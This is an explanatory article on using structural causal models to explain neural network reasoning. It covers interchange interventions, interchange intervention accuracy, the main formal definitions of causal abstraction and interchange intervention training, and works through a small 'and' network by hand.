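# Structural causal models as explanations of neural network reasoning

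## Causal models, and why matching outputs is not enough

A structural causal model, or causal model, describes a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that sets its value from the values of certain others. The approach dates back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Economists, epidemiologists and philosophers now use it to reason about what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. Researchers have recently begun to offer causal models as explanations of artificial neural networks too. A trained network produces its answers through very many arithmetic steps that mean nothing to a human reader. It may still be carrying out a short procedure that a person could draw as a graph of five or six variables, in which case the graph explains the network's answers.

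A causal graph can give the right answer for every input and still describe a procedure that the network does not follow, so matching outputs is not enough to show that the graph explains the network's reasoning. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network's low-level details. An explanation is faithful here if it describes the process that actually produces the output.

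### Variables, equations and interventions

A gas grill serves as the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Three equations cover it:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The variables on the right of an equation are the parents of the variable on the left, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Gas level is a parent of Flame but not of Meat cooked, since it affects the meat only through the flame. To run the model, we set the four variables that have no parents and compute the rest from the equations. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level is 3,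 the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. In the model, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant. Suppose somebody sets the flame to low regardless of the gas level. The second equation becomes Flame = 1, and the meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because no arrow leads from the flame back to the gas. Turning the knob down to 1 would also have given rare meat, but with a gas level of 1, so the two interventions produce the same output while leaving the grill in different states.

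A causal model M consists of a set of variables V and, for each variable X in V, a function F_X that computes the value of X from the values of its parents. Y is a parent of X if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes X. Variables without parents are inputs, those without children are outputs, and the rest are intermediate variables. Intervening to set X to x gives a new model, identical to M except that the constant x replaces F_X.

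### The network as a causal model

A neural network already fits this definition. It represents an input as a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. In causal terms, each neuron is a variable, the neurons that feed it are its parents, and the weighted sum and any non-linear function form its equation.

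*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a network small enough to write out. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first two hidden neurons are h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), so when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, they take the values 1 and 0. Holding h1 at 0 is the same operation as setting the flame. The inputs keep their values, and the later layers compute what they would have if x1 and x2 had been equal. A large language model has many more variables and more elaborate equations, but one can intervene on it in the same way.

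Neural networks are more accessible than most objects of scientific study. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, and can rerun the same input as often as they like with a single number changed. A doctor testing a blood-pressure drug cannot rerun the same patient without it, and has to approximate an intervention by randomly assigning the drug to many patients. A network's causal model also leaves nothing out, whereas the grill model takes for granted that there is enough oxygen to feed the flame. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose parts nobody can measure or manipulate with perfect precision. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask their readers to imagine a science of the mind with unlimited access to every neuron, and remark that researchers often already have such access to artificial networks, limited only by computing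 resources.

They also recall a long line of philosophers and cognitive scientists who argued that such access would still leave us far from understanding thought. Likewise, the causal model with one variable per neuron is correct in every detail but of little use to somebody who wants to know whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, two of the questions that researchers at the Stanford AI Lab list in an overview of this approach. Answering those questions requires a causal model with few variables, each of which a person understands. For many tasks such a model is easy to write down. The natural way to check it is to measure how often it and the network agree on the same inputs, which is known as behavioural accuracy. Low behavioural accuracy is evidence against the model, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence for it than it appears to be.

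### Two formulas with one truth table

Here are two procedures for combining three statements, o1, o2 and o3, each of which is either true or false. Procedure A computes (o1 and o2) or o3 by first working out p = "o1 and o2", then returning "p or o3". Procedure B computes (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) by first working out q = "o1 or o3" and r = "o2 or o3", then returning "q and r". Both come from *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small language model on this task and notes that training on input-output pairs alone leaves the model free to use either formula. All the values are as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

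| o1 | o2 | o3 | p (A) | q (B) | r (B) | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two procedures give the same output on all eight inputs, but their intermediate values differ. The variable p is true on two of the inputs, while q and r are each true on six. The procedures are not relabellings of each other either, because q and r do not determine p. Procedure B computes the same pair of values for q and r when only o3 is true as when only o3 is false, but p is false in the first case and true in the second.

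When o1 is true, o2 is false and o3 is true, both procedures return true. In procedure A, p is false, so the output is "false or true". In procedure B, q and r are both true, so the output is "true and true". If q is set to false, a value it normally takes when o1 and o3 are both false, B computes "false and true" and its output changes to false. No intervention on p, the only intermediate variable in A, can change A's output on this input, because o3 is true and feeds directly into the final "or". In B, o3 affects the output only through q and r, so setting either one to false makes the output false.

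When all three statements are false, the pattern reverses. Setting p to true flips the output of A, but B still returns false unless q and r are changed together. Other inputs are less informative. If o1 is true and the other two statements are false, one well-chosen change flips the output of either procedure, so finding the difference depends on the choice of input.

The difference between the two formulas matters to anyone who wants to monitor or edit the network's internal values, since a plan to correct p is useless in a network that computes q and r. It does not matter to a user who only reads the answers, because the two formulas give the same output for every input. Real networks are harder to compare because nobody can run a language model on every possible sentence, so two procedures that agree on a test set may disagree elsewhere. The Stanford AI Lab researchers point out that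 networks are used in settings whose inputs differ from those in the tests. Testing more inputs can help, but even an exhaustive test of behaviour could not show which of the two formulas a network uses.

### Probes

The next step is to look for the intermediate values inside the network. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a value, such as p, from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the information is present at that place. However, later layers may not use it, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes in its review of the method.

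In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a network that encodes values it doesn't use. It adds three numbers x, y and z using three hidden neurons. The first holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output neuron copies the second and gives the other two a weight of zero. One probe reads x + y off the first neuron without error, and another reads z off the third. A researcher with only these probes would naturally conclude that the network adds x and y, then adds z to their sum. An intervention on the first neuron shows that it does not. On the input (1, 2, 3), this neuron holds 3. If it is set to 9, the value it takes on the input (4, 5, 6), a network that followed that procedure would return 9 + 3 = 12, but this one still returns 6.

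The same thing can happen in trained networks because two things may vary together when a third affects both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. The probe's success shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer causes the refusal, since earlier layers may encode another concept that influences both the layer's activations and the refusal. Telling these cases apart requires changing the activations and observing the output.

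The gap between what probes can decode and what a network uses varies a good deal. In their 2021 work, Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They looked for where it stores the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes could read that relation at nearly every location tested, but interventions found only a few where it affected the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a starker case in networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth, distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the most recent one still open). Erasing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking the network's attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined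 it. Erasing a direction and blocking attention are different operations, so their effects are not strictly comparable, but an effect near zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network relies on depth.

The results on larger models are more mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. They split the activations into separate features and disabled some of them. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for equally large groups of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The model therefore also used part of what the probe used, but the probe's accuracy did not show which part. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language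 Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts could be decoded in all four models tested. Editing the decoded directions affected word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B. A successful probe is therefore a reasonable hint about where to intervene, and the Stanford AI Lab researchers have used probes this way.

### Testing for a procedure and training for it

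One practical question is how to tell whether a trained network follows a given causal graph, when the graph has a few named variables and the network has many unlabeled neurons. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value in the network's run on one input with the corresponding value from its run on a second input. The 9 in the adding network came from a second run in this way.

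Ordinary training cannot be relied on to make a network follow the causal graph, because it corrects only the outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "and". Its outputs already meet the ordinary training objective, but it fails some interchange interventions. After one more training update aimed at those interventions, it passes them all.

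## The test a causal graph must pass to explain a network

An interchange intervention, or swap, runs the network on one input, the base input, but replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on another input, the source input. The causal model undergoes the same swap and passes the test if its output matches the network's.

A researcher must first state where in the network each variable of the causal model is supposed to be. This pairing of variables with parts of the network's internal state is the alignment. It might pair "are the first two items equal?" with four neurons in a middle layer. Testing the pairing takes five steps:

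1. Run the network on the source input and store the activations of those four neurons.
2. Run the network on the base input, overwrite the four neurons with the stored activations, and let everything downstream run as usual.
3. Read the output.
4. Do the same with the causal model: store the variable's value on the source input, put it into the run on the base input, and read the output.
5. Check whether the two outputs match.

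One can set a variable of the causal model to "true" directly, but nobody knows in advance which activations stand for "true" in the network, so one takes them from a source input for which the variable is true. If the items are equal in the source input and unequal in the base input, swapping in the source activations should affect the network's output in the same way as the causal model's. If the items are equal in both, the output should stay the same, even though the source activations may be quite different from the base ones.

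*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* gives the formulas. For a model M and a variable or group of variables V, let V(s) be the value of V when M runs on input s. A swap with base input b and source input s is then

Swap(M, b, s, V) = the output of M on b, with V held at V(s).

M can be the causal model C or the network N, since a network is itself a causal model. Let Π(V) be the neurons aligned with V, and let κ be the rule that turns the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable label. With respect to V, C is a causal abstraction of N if, for every b and s,

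Swap(C, b, s, V) = κ(Swap(N, b, s, Π(V))).

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which this equation holds. With n possible inputs there are n² ordered pairs, so

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[Swap(C, b, s, V) = κ(Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)))],

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s), and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. An IIA of 1 means that the causal abstraction relation holds. For most tasks n² is far too large to test in full, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

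### A correct network that fails six swaps

The paper's "and" network, mentioned earlier, is small enough to check by hand. The causal model has two intermediate variables, V1 = x1 and V2 = x2, and its output is "V1 and V2". The network has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, aligned with V1 and V2:

- h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2
- h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2

The network outputs true if h1 + h2 − 1 is above 0, and false if it is 0 or below. On the four possible inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, it gives the following.

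| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |

Every answer is correct, so behavioural accuracy is 100%. We can swap V1 using (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source input. In the causal model, V1 is true on the source input and V2 is true on the base input, so the output after the swap is true. In the network, h1 is 0.45 on the source input and h2 is 0.5 on the base input. Their sum is 0.95, which is less than 1, so the output is false.

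Four base inputs, four source inputs and two variables make 32 swaps in all. The network and the causal model disagree on these six:

| Variable swapped | Base | Source | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Network | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 | false | true |
| V1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | false | true |
| V1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
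| V2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 | false | true |
| V2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
| V2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | false | true |

The third row is perhaps the oddest. The first statement is true in both inputs, so replacing V1 with its value from the source input changes nothing in the causal model. But in the network, the same swap lowers h1 from 0.5 to 0.45 and flips the answer from true to false.

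All six failures have the same cause. Each neuron mostly reflects one input but also carries a trace of 0.05 from the other. When both inputs are true, the two main contributions add up to 0.95 and the two traces bring the total to 1.05. Losing either trace leaves exactly 1, which is not enough. The network therefore depends on h1 carrying a little information about x2, while V1 in the causal model carries none. Ordinary inputs cannot expose this difference because they produce only the four pairs of activations in the first table, and the pair (0.45, 0.5) arises only through a swap.

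The network passes 26 of the 32 swaps, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. This score makes the match between the network and the causal model look better than it is. In eight of the swaps, the base and source inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and any network with perfect behavioural accuracy passes. The causal model's output is false in 24 of the 32, so a network that always returned false would score 75%. Only eight swaps should change the output, and the network fails four of them. The score also depends on whether a sum of exactly 0 counts as true or false. If it counted as true, the answers on ordinary inputs would stay the same, but only two swaps would fail and IIA would rise to 93.75%.

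### Stricter and looser definitions

Passing every swap is one of several ways a detailed causal model can match a coarse one, and different kinds of match support different conclusions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a series of increasingly strict definitions of a match. One of their examples is a vote on a proposition. The detailed model has a variable for each of 99 voters and each of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the voters with three variables, each counting the votes in favour within a group of 33. A function τ maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, here by adding up the votes in each group.

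One can now work out what an advertisement does either by running it in the detailed model and translating the result, or by running it in the coarse model directly. If the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one, both methods give the same state for every intervention under consideration.

Whether two models match depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose that X2 copies X1 in one model, and that neither variable affects the other in a second model. If the only permitted intervention in the first model is to set X1, and the only one in the second is to set both variables to the same value, the two models match perfectly, even though X1 affects X2 only in the first. To rule out such cases, Beckers and Halpern derive the correspondence between interventions from τ itself. They call an abstraction strong if, in addition, every possible intervention on the coarse model has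 a counterpart in the detailed one.

A sensible-looking coarse model of a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the upper half cannot be all black while the left half is all white. Because the two variables cannot be set independently, the model is not a strong abstraction of the grid.

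If a causal model is a strong abstraction of a network, then any question about what would happen if one of the model's variables changed has the same answer in both. But it may still be hard to locate that variable in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that τ may be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network's behaviour.

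Constructive abstraction deals with this by also requiring each variable of the coarse model to have its own group of variables in the detailed model. The groups cannot overlap, though some detailed variables may belong to no group. In a network, a researcher can then identify the neurons that hold one variable and overwrite them without overwriting those that hold any other. Beckers and Halpern expected this definition to be the most useful in practice. They also conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive, which refute the conjecture unless those conditions exclude them.

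Constructive abstraction is often too strict for neural networks, because a single neuron can help represent several concepts. A distributed abstraction allows for this by first applying an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. It then pairs the causal graph's variables with these coordinates instead of with neurons. The map is often a rotation, but any invertible function fits the definition.

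The "and" network shows how much difference this makes. Define two new coordinates:

- u1 = (0.5h1 − 0.05h2) / 0.2225
- u2 = (0.45h2 − 0.05h1) / 0.2225

On each of the four inputs, u1 equals x1 and u2 equals x2. In the failed swap above, the base input (0, 1) has u1 = 0 and u2 = 1, and the source input has u1 = 1. Swapping u1 instead of h1 gives u1 = 1 and u2 = 1. These values convert back to the activations h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.55, and the output is true, as the causal model requires. Every other swap also gives the required output, because the result is always a state that the network reaches on an ordinary input. IIA is therefore 100% with this alignment map and 81.25% without it, although the weights are the same.

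In a distributed abstraction, a researcher can still edit a variable, but only through the map, because no neuron or group of neurons holds it alone. How much a match reveals depends on how freely the researcher can choose the map, and some researchers think the definition is too permissive.

### The version that researchers test

Every swap so far has put in a value that the network produces on some input. Strong abstraction also covers values the network never produces, such as h1 = 0.7, which does not occur on any of the four inputs. The swaps don't determine whether 0.7 means that V1 is true.

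Beckers and Halpern require the translation from neurons to variables to cover every possible value. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues relax this requirement and leave the translation undefined for values that no input produces. For each input, they map the activations of the aligned neurons to the value that the variable has on that input. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting relation an input-restricted abstraction and observe that machine learning practitioners typically use this version.

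An input-restricted match supports only the conclusion that the causal model correctly describes what happens when aligned parts of the network are set to values they take on some input. These values can come from different inputs, so they may form a combination that no single input produces, such as (0.45, 0.5) in the "and" network. An engineer cannot rely on the model to predict the effect of doubling an activation or adding a large number to it.

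Building the translation from runs also fails when two inputs produce identical activations at the aligned location but different values of the variable, because the same state would have to stand for both values. In the two formulas compared earlier, q and r have the same values when only o3 is true as when only o3 is false, but p is false in the first case and true in the second. If a layer holds only q and r, p cannot be aligned with any part of it. The swap test detects this. With an all-false base input, procedure A returns false after p is swapped in from the first of these inputs and true after it is swapped in from the second. The network receives the same activations in both swaps, so it gives the same answer and fails at least one of them.

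If the causal model has several intermediate variables, a complete test also swaps them together, each from its own source input. For example, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The causal model has one variable for each pair. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 swaps for each variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. They used a program to confirm that the network and the causal model agree on all of them. Testing every swap is feasible for a toy task but not for sentences.

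### The first tests on language networks

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They tried it on BERT, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun, where one noun is more general than the other. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the inference, so if the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

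A causal model can solve the task with one intermediate variable that records which of the two nouns is more general. This variable determines the answer, and "not" reverses it. After training on a large general collection of sentence pairs, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was apparently ignoring the negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90% on negated pairs whose nouns had not appeared with "not" during training. The causal model was now a plausible explanation of BERT's behaviour, but these results did not show whether BERT had an internal state that worked like the variable.

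Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where that state might be, three in each of BERT's twelve layers: the two nouns that differ and a special marker that BERT adds to the start of every input. They ran a random selection of swaps at each place and chose the most promising place, the noun in the second sentence at the third layer. There they ran about seven million swaps, one for every ordered pair of examples. In one type of swap, the base example is a negated pair about trees and elms, and the source example is an unnegated pair about pugs and dogs. Going from trees to elms makes the noun more specific, and going from pugs to dogs makes it more general. If the chosen place holds the variable, the swap should change BERT's answer from "follows" to "does not follow".

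They then searched for sets of examples in which BERT's answer matched the causal model's after every swap, and found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In each set, many swaps changed BERT's answer, so the matches did not all come from swaps that had no effect. If swaps had altered the output at random, the expected number of matching sets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸.

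This is good evidence that the agreement was not a coincidence, but it covers little of the data. The largest set holds less than 4% of the examples and only 13 of the 69 distinct nouns that appear as the more specific word, so "partially" in the paper's title is accurate. The search could also have missed larger sets, because it greedily added one example at a time and covered only one place in BERT in full. BERT might keep the variable in different places for different inputs, or in only some of the neurons at one place. A failed swap is therefore evidence against a causal model combined with a particular alignment, and the error may be in the alignment.

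Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a harder task in 2021. The sentences combined quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs, as in "every baker eats no bread". The causal model was a tree that computed the relations between matching words in the two sentences, combined these into relations between phrases, and finally computed the relation between the whole sentences. BERT reached 88.5% on the test set, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, reached 46.3%. For each variable in the tree, the researchers drew 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs at many places in the network. Each of the 154 combinations of a variable and a BERT layer took a little over an hour.

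They again measured success by the largest set of examples on which the causal model held exactly. If each example is a dot, and a line joins two dots when the swaps between them succeed in both directions, this set is the largest group of dots in which every pair is joined, provided that at least one swap in the group should change the answer. The "and" network scores low on this measure before its extra training. For either variable, the largest such set is (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of the four inputs, although IIA is above 80%.

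For almost every variable in the tree, BERT matched the causal model on a substantial set of examples, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller. The BiLSTM's poor accuracy does not directly explain the gap, because the samples for each network included only examples it had answered correctly. BERT's training may partly explain its match with the tree. The training data included labels for the relations between whole sentences and for those between phrases, which are the values of the tree's intermediate variables. Without the phrase labels, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. A network trained only on whole-sentence answers might therefore not develop the same internal match.

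### What a partial score means

Large trained networks almost never pass every swap, so a definition that they either meet or fail is of limited use. *Causal Abstraction* generalises it to a score for how closely one model approximates another. To get a score, a researcher has to make three choices:

- a function Sim that measures how similar or different two states of the causal model are
- a probability distribution P over interventions, which determines how often each one counts
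- a statistic S, such as the average, that turns the individual results into one number.

For each intervention I drawn from P, let N_I be the state the network ends up in, and let C_ω(I) be the state of the causal model after the matching intervention ω(I). The score is

S[Sim(τ(N_I), C_ω(I))],

where τ translates the network's state into the causal model's terms, as before. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, P covers the aligned swaps, and S is the average. If P is restricted further, to swaps in which the base and source inputs are identical, IIA reduces to behavioural accuracy.

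Each of the three choices can change the result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that adds whole numbers and a coarser one that handles only multiples of ten. The coarse model rounds both numbers down before adding. For 17 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which introduced the idea of a graded match, uses the largest error, here 10, instead of the average.

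The choice of measure matters even more for the "and" network. If we judge the network by its worst swap, it fails completely, since one disagreement between true and false counts as much as six. But it comes very close to passing if we measure how far its sums fall short of the threshold, because two of the six are short by 0.05 and the other four equal the threshold exactly. IIA falls between these two results.

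According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the higher the IIA, the more justified one is in reasoning about the causal model in place of the network. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an average doesn't show which swaps fail. The "and" network is wrong whenever the causal model's output after a swap is true, except when the base and source inputs are both (1, 1) and nothing changes. Anyone who used the causal model to predict how to turn a "false" into a "true" by editing V1 or V2 would therefore be wrong every time, despite an IIA of 81.25%. It helps to report IIA separately for swaps that should change the output, and to compare it with the score of a network that always gives the most common answer.

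Geiger and colleagues let the user decide how close a match is good enough. They suggest that a safety-critical use might require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs, while errors on others matter less. A researcher can give the critical inputs more weight in P, or test them separately and accept no failures.

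## Training a network to match a causal model

The causal model gives the output the network should produce after any swap, so each swap can serve as a training example with that output as its label. Interchange intervention training (IIT), introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, adjusts the network's weights on these examples until the network passes the test.

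The researcher chooses the causal model and the alignment in advance and keeps both fixed. Each training step runs one swap from the test, then changes the weights slightly, in the direction that brings the network's output closer to the causal model's. If N_θ is the network with weights θ, the quantity to minimise is

L_IIT(θ) = Σ Loss(Swap(C, b, s, V), Swap(N_θ, b, s, Π(V))),

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s). A common choice for Loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. The rule κ, which turns the network's raw output into an answer, does not appear in this formula. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the answer as it was, so the answer alone would not show which way to move them. The raw output does change.

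In pseudocode, with η for the step size:

```
repeat:
    b, s  = two inputs from the training data
    V     = an intermediate variable of C
    label = Swap(C, b, s, V)
    act   = activations of Π(V) when N runs on s
    out   = output of N on b, with Π(V) set to act
    loss  = λ1 · Loss(correct answer for b, output of N on b)
          + λ2 · Loss(label, out)
    θ     = θ − η · (gradient of loss with respect to θ)
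```

The λ1 term is the ordinary training loss. The full sum already contains it, because a swap between identical base and source inputs changes nothing. But random pairs are rarely identical, so researchers usually add the term separately. If the causal model has several intermediate variables, each gets its own IIT loss, in which the other variables take the values their equations give.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the structure that IIT imposes. That structure can be a trained network instead of a small graph. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) uses a "teacher" network as the causal model and pairs groups of its neurons with groups in a "student" network. When both models give probabilities, the loss can compare them directly. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains the decisions of multimodal classifiers,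 does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

### Why both runs change the weights

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. In a swap, the activations of the aligned neurons come from the source run, so backpropagation continues from those neurons into the source run. It continues from the other neurons in the same layer into the base run. A weight in an earlier layer can contribute to the error through both runs, in which case backpropagation adds the two contributions.

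Let A(s) be the activations of the aligned neurons on the source input, and R(b) those of the rest of the layer on the base input. For a weight w below the swap,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂A × ∂A(s)/∂w + ∂L/∂R × ∂R(b)/∂w.

The "and" network from the previous section is too small to show both terms at once, because each of its lower weights feeds only one hidden neuron. Suppose we add an earlier weight a, currently 1, that multiplies x1 before it reaches either neuron. Then h1 = 0.45·a·x1 + 0.05x2 and h2 = 0.05·a·x1 + 0.5x2. After a swap of h1, raising a changes the sum h1 + h2 at the rate

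0.45 × (x1 in the source) + 0.05 × (x1 in the base).

If x1 is true in both inputs, both runs contribute to the update of a.

In a test, one can treat the stored source activations as constants. Doing so in training would remove the source term, so the updates would change how later layers use the aligned neurons, but swaps would not correct what those neurons hold.

### One update of the "and" network

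The "and" network fails six swaps, including the swap of V1 with (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base. The label is "true", but h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, so the network's output z = h1 + h2 − 1 is −0.05.

The logistic loss first converts z into a probability of "true":

1 / (1 + e^0.05) = 0.4875.

The loss is −ln 0.4875 = 0.718, and its derivative with respect to z is 0.4875 − 1 = −0.5125. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter therefore changes by 0.1 × 0.5125 = 0.05125 times the derivative of z with respect to that parameter.

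| Parameter | Rate at which z increases with it | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 to h1 | x1 in the source = 1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight from x2 to h1 | x2 in the source = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight from x1 to h2 | x1 in the base = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight from x2 to h2 | x2 in the base = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
| Output weight of h1 | h1 = 0.45 | 1 | 1.0231 |
| Output weight of h2 | h2 = 0.5 | 1 | 1.0256 |
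| Bias | 1 | −1 | −0.9488 |

The network now outputs "true" if 1.0231·h1 + 1.0256·h2 is above 0.9488. On the four inputs, the two neurons contribute the following amounts to this sum.

| Input (x1, x2) | 1.0231·h1 | 1.0256·h2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5128 | 0.0513 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0512 | 0.5654 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5640 | 0.6167 |

After any swap, the network adds an entry from the middle column to one from the right-hand column, so there are only 16 sums to check. The causal model's output is true when the h1 entry comes from an input with x1 true and the h2 entry comes from one with x2 true. The smallest sum that should give "true" is 0.5128 + 0.5654, or about 1.078, and the largest that should give "false" is 0.0512 + 0.6167, or about 0.668. The threshold of 0.9488 lies between the two, so all 32 swaps now agree with the causal model. Without a swap, the network adds the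 two entries in the input's own row, and its four answers are the same as before.

One step was enough because all six failures had the same cause: without the traces of 0.05, the network could not reach its threshold. The update strengthened the main weights and lowered the threshold, so losing a trace no longer changes an answer. The traces remain, and the neuron h1 still has a different activation on each of the four inputs, so it still encodes x2 as well as x1. An IIA of 100% shows only that this extra information doesn't affect the answer after any of these swaps.

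### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to V, under the chosen alignment. The proof assumes that Loss is never negative and is zero only when the network's answer equals the label. The IIT loss is a sum of these non-negative terms, so it can be zero only if every term is zero. The network and the causal model then agree on every swap, which is the definition of causal abstraction.

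The abstraction can hold even when the loss is well above zero. After the update above, the network passes every swap, but on the pair it has just trained on, z is 0.129, the probability of "true" is 0.53 and the loss is still 0.63. Abstraction requires only the right answer, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of that answer and never quite reaches zero. With two possible answers, a loss below ln 2, about 0.693, means that the right answer has a probability above one half, so the abstraction holds if the loss on every pair is below that level. A low average loss is not enough, because it can hide a few pairs with a high loss.

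Nobody can check every pair of inputs on a realistic task. When the inventors of IIT applied it to BERT, they drew 50,000 base inputs from a training set of 500,000 sentence pairs and combined each with 20 source inputs, which gave a million of the 250 billion possible swaps. They tried to choose half of the sources so that the swap would make a difference, and reported in another experiment that the choice of pairs affected performance. A low loss on such a sample is good evidence about similar swaps, but it does not provide the guarantee that checking every pair would.

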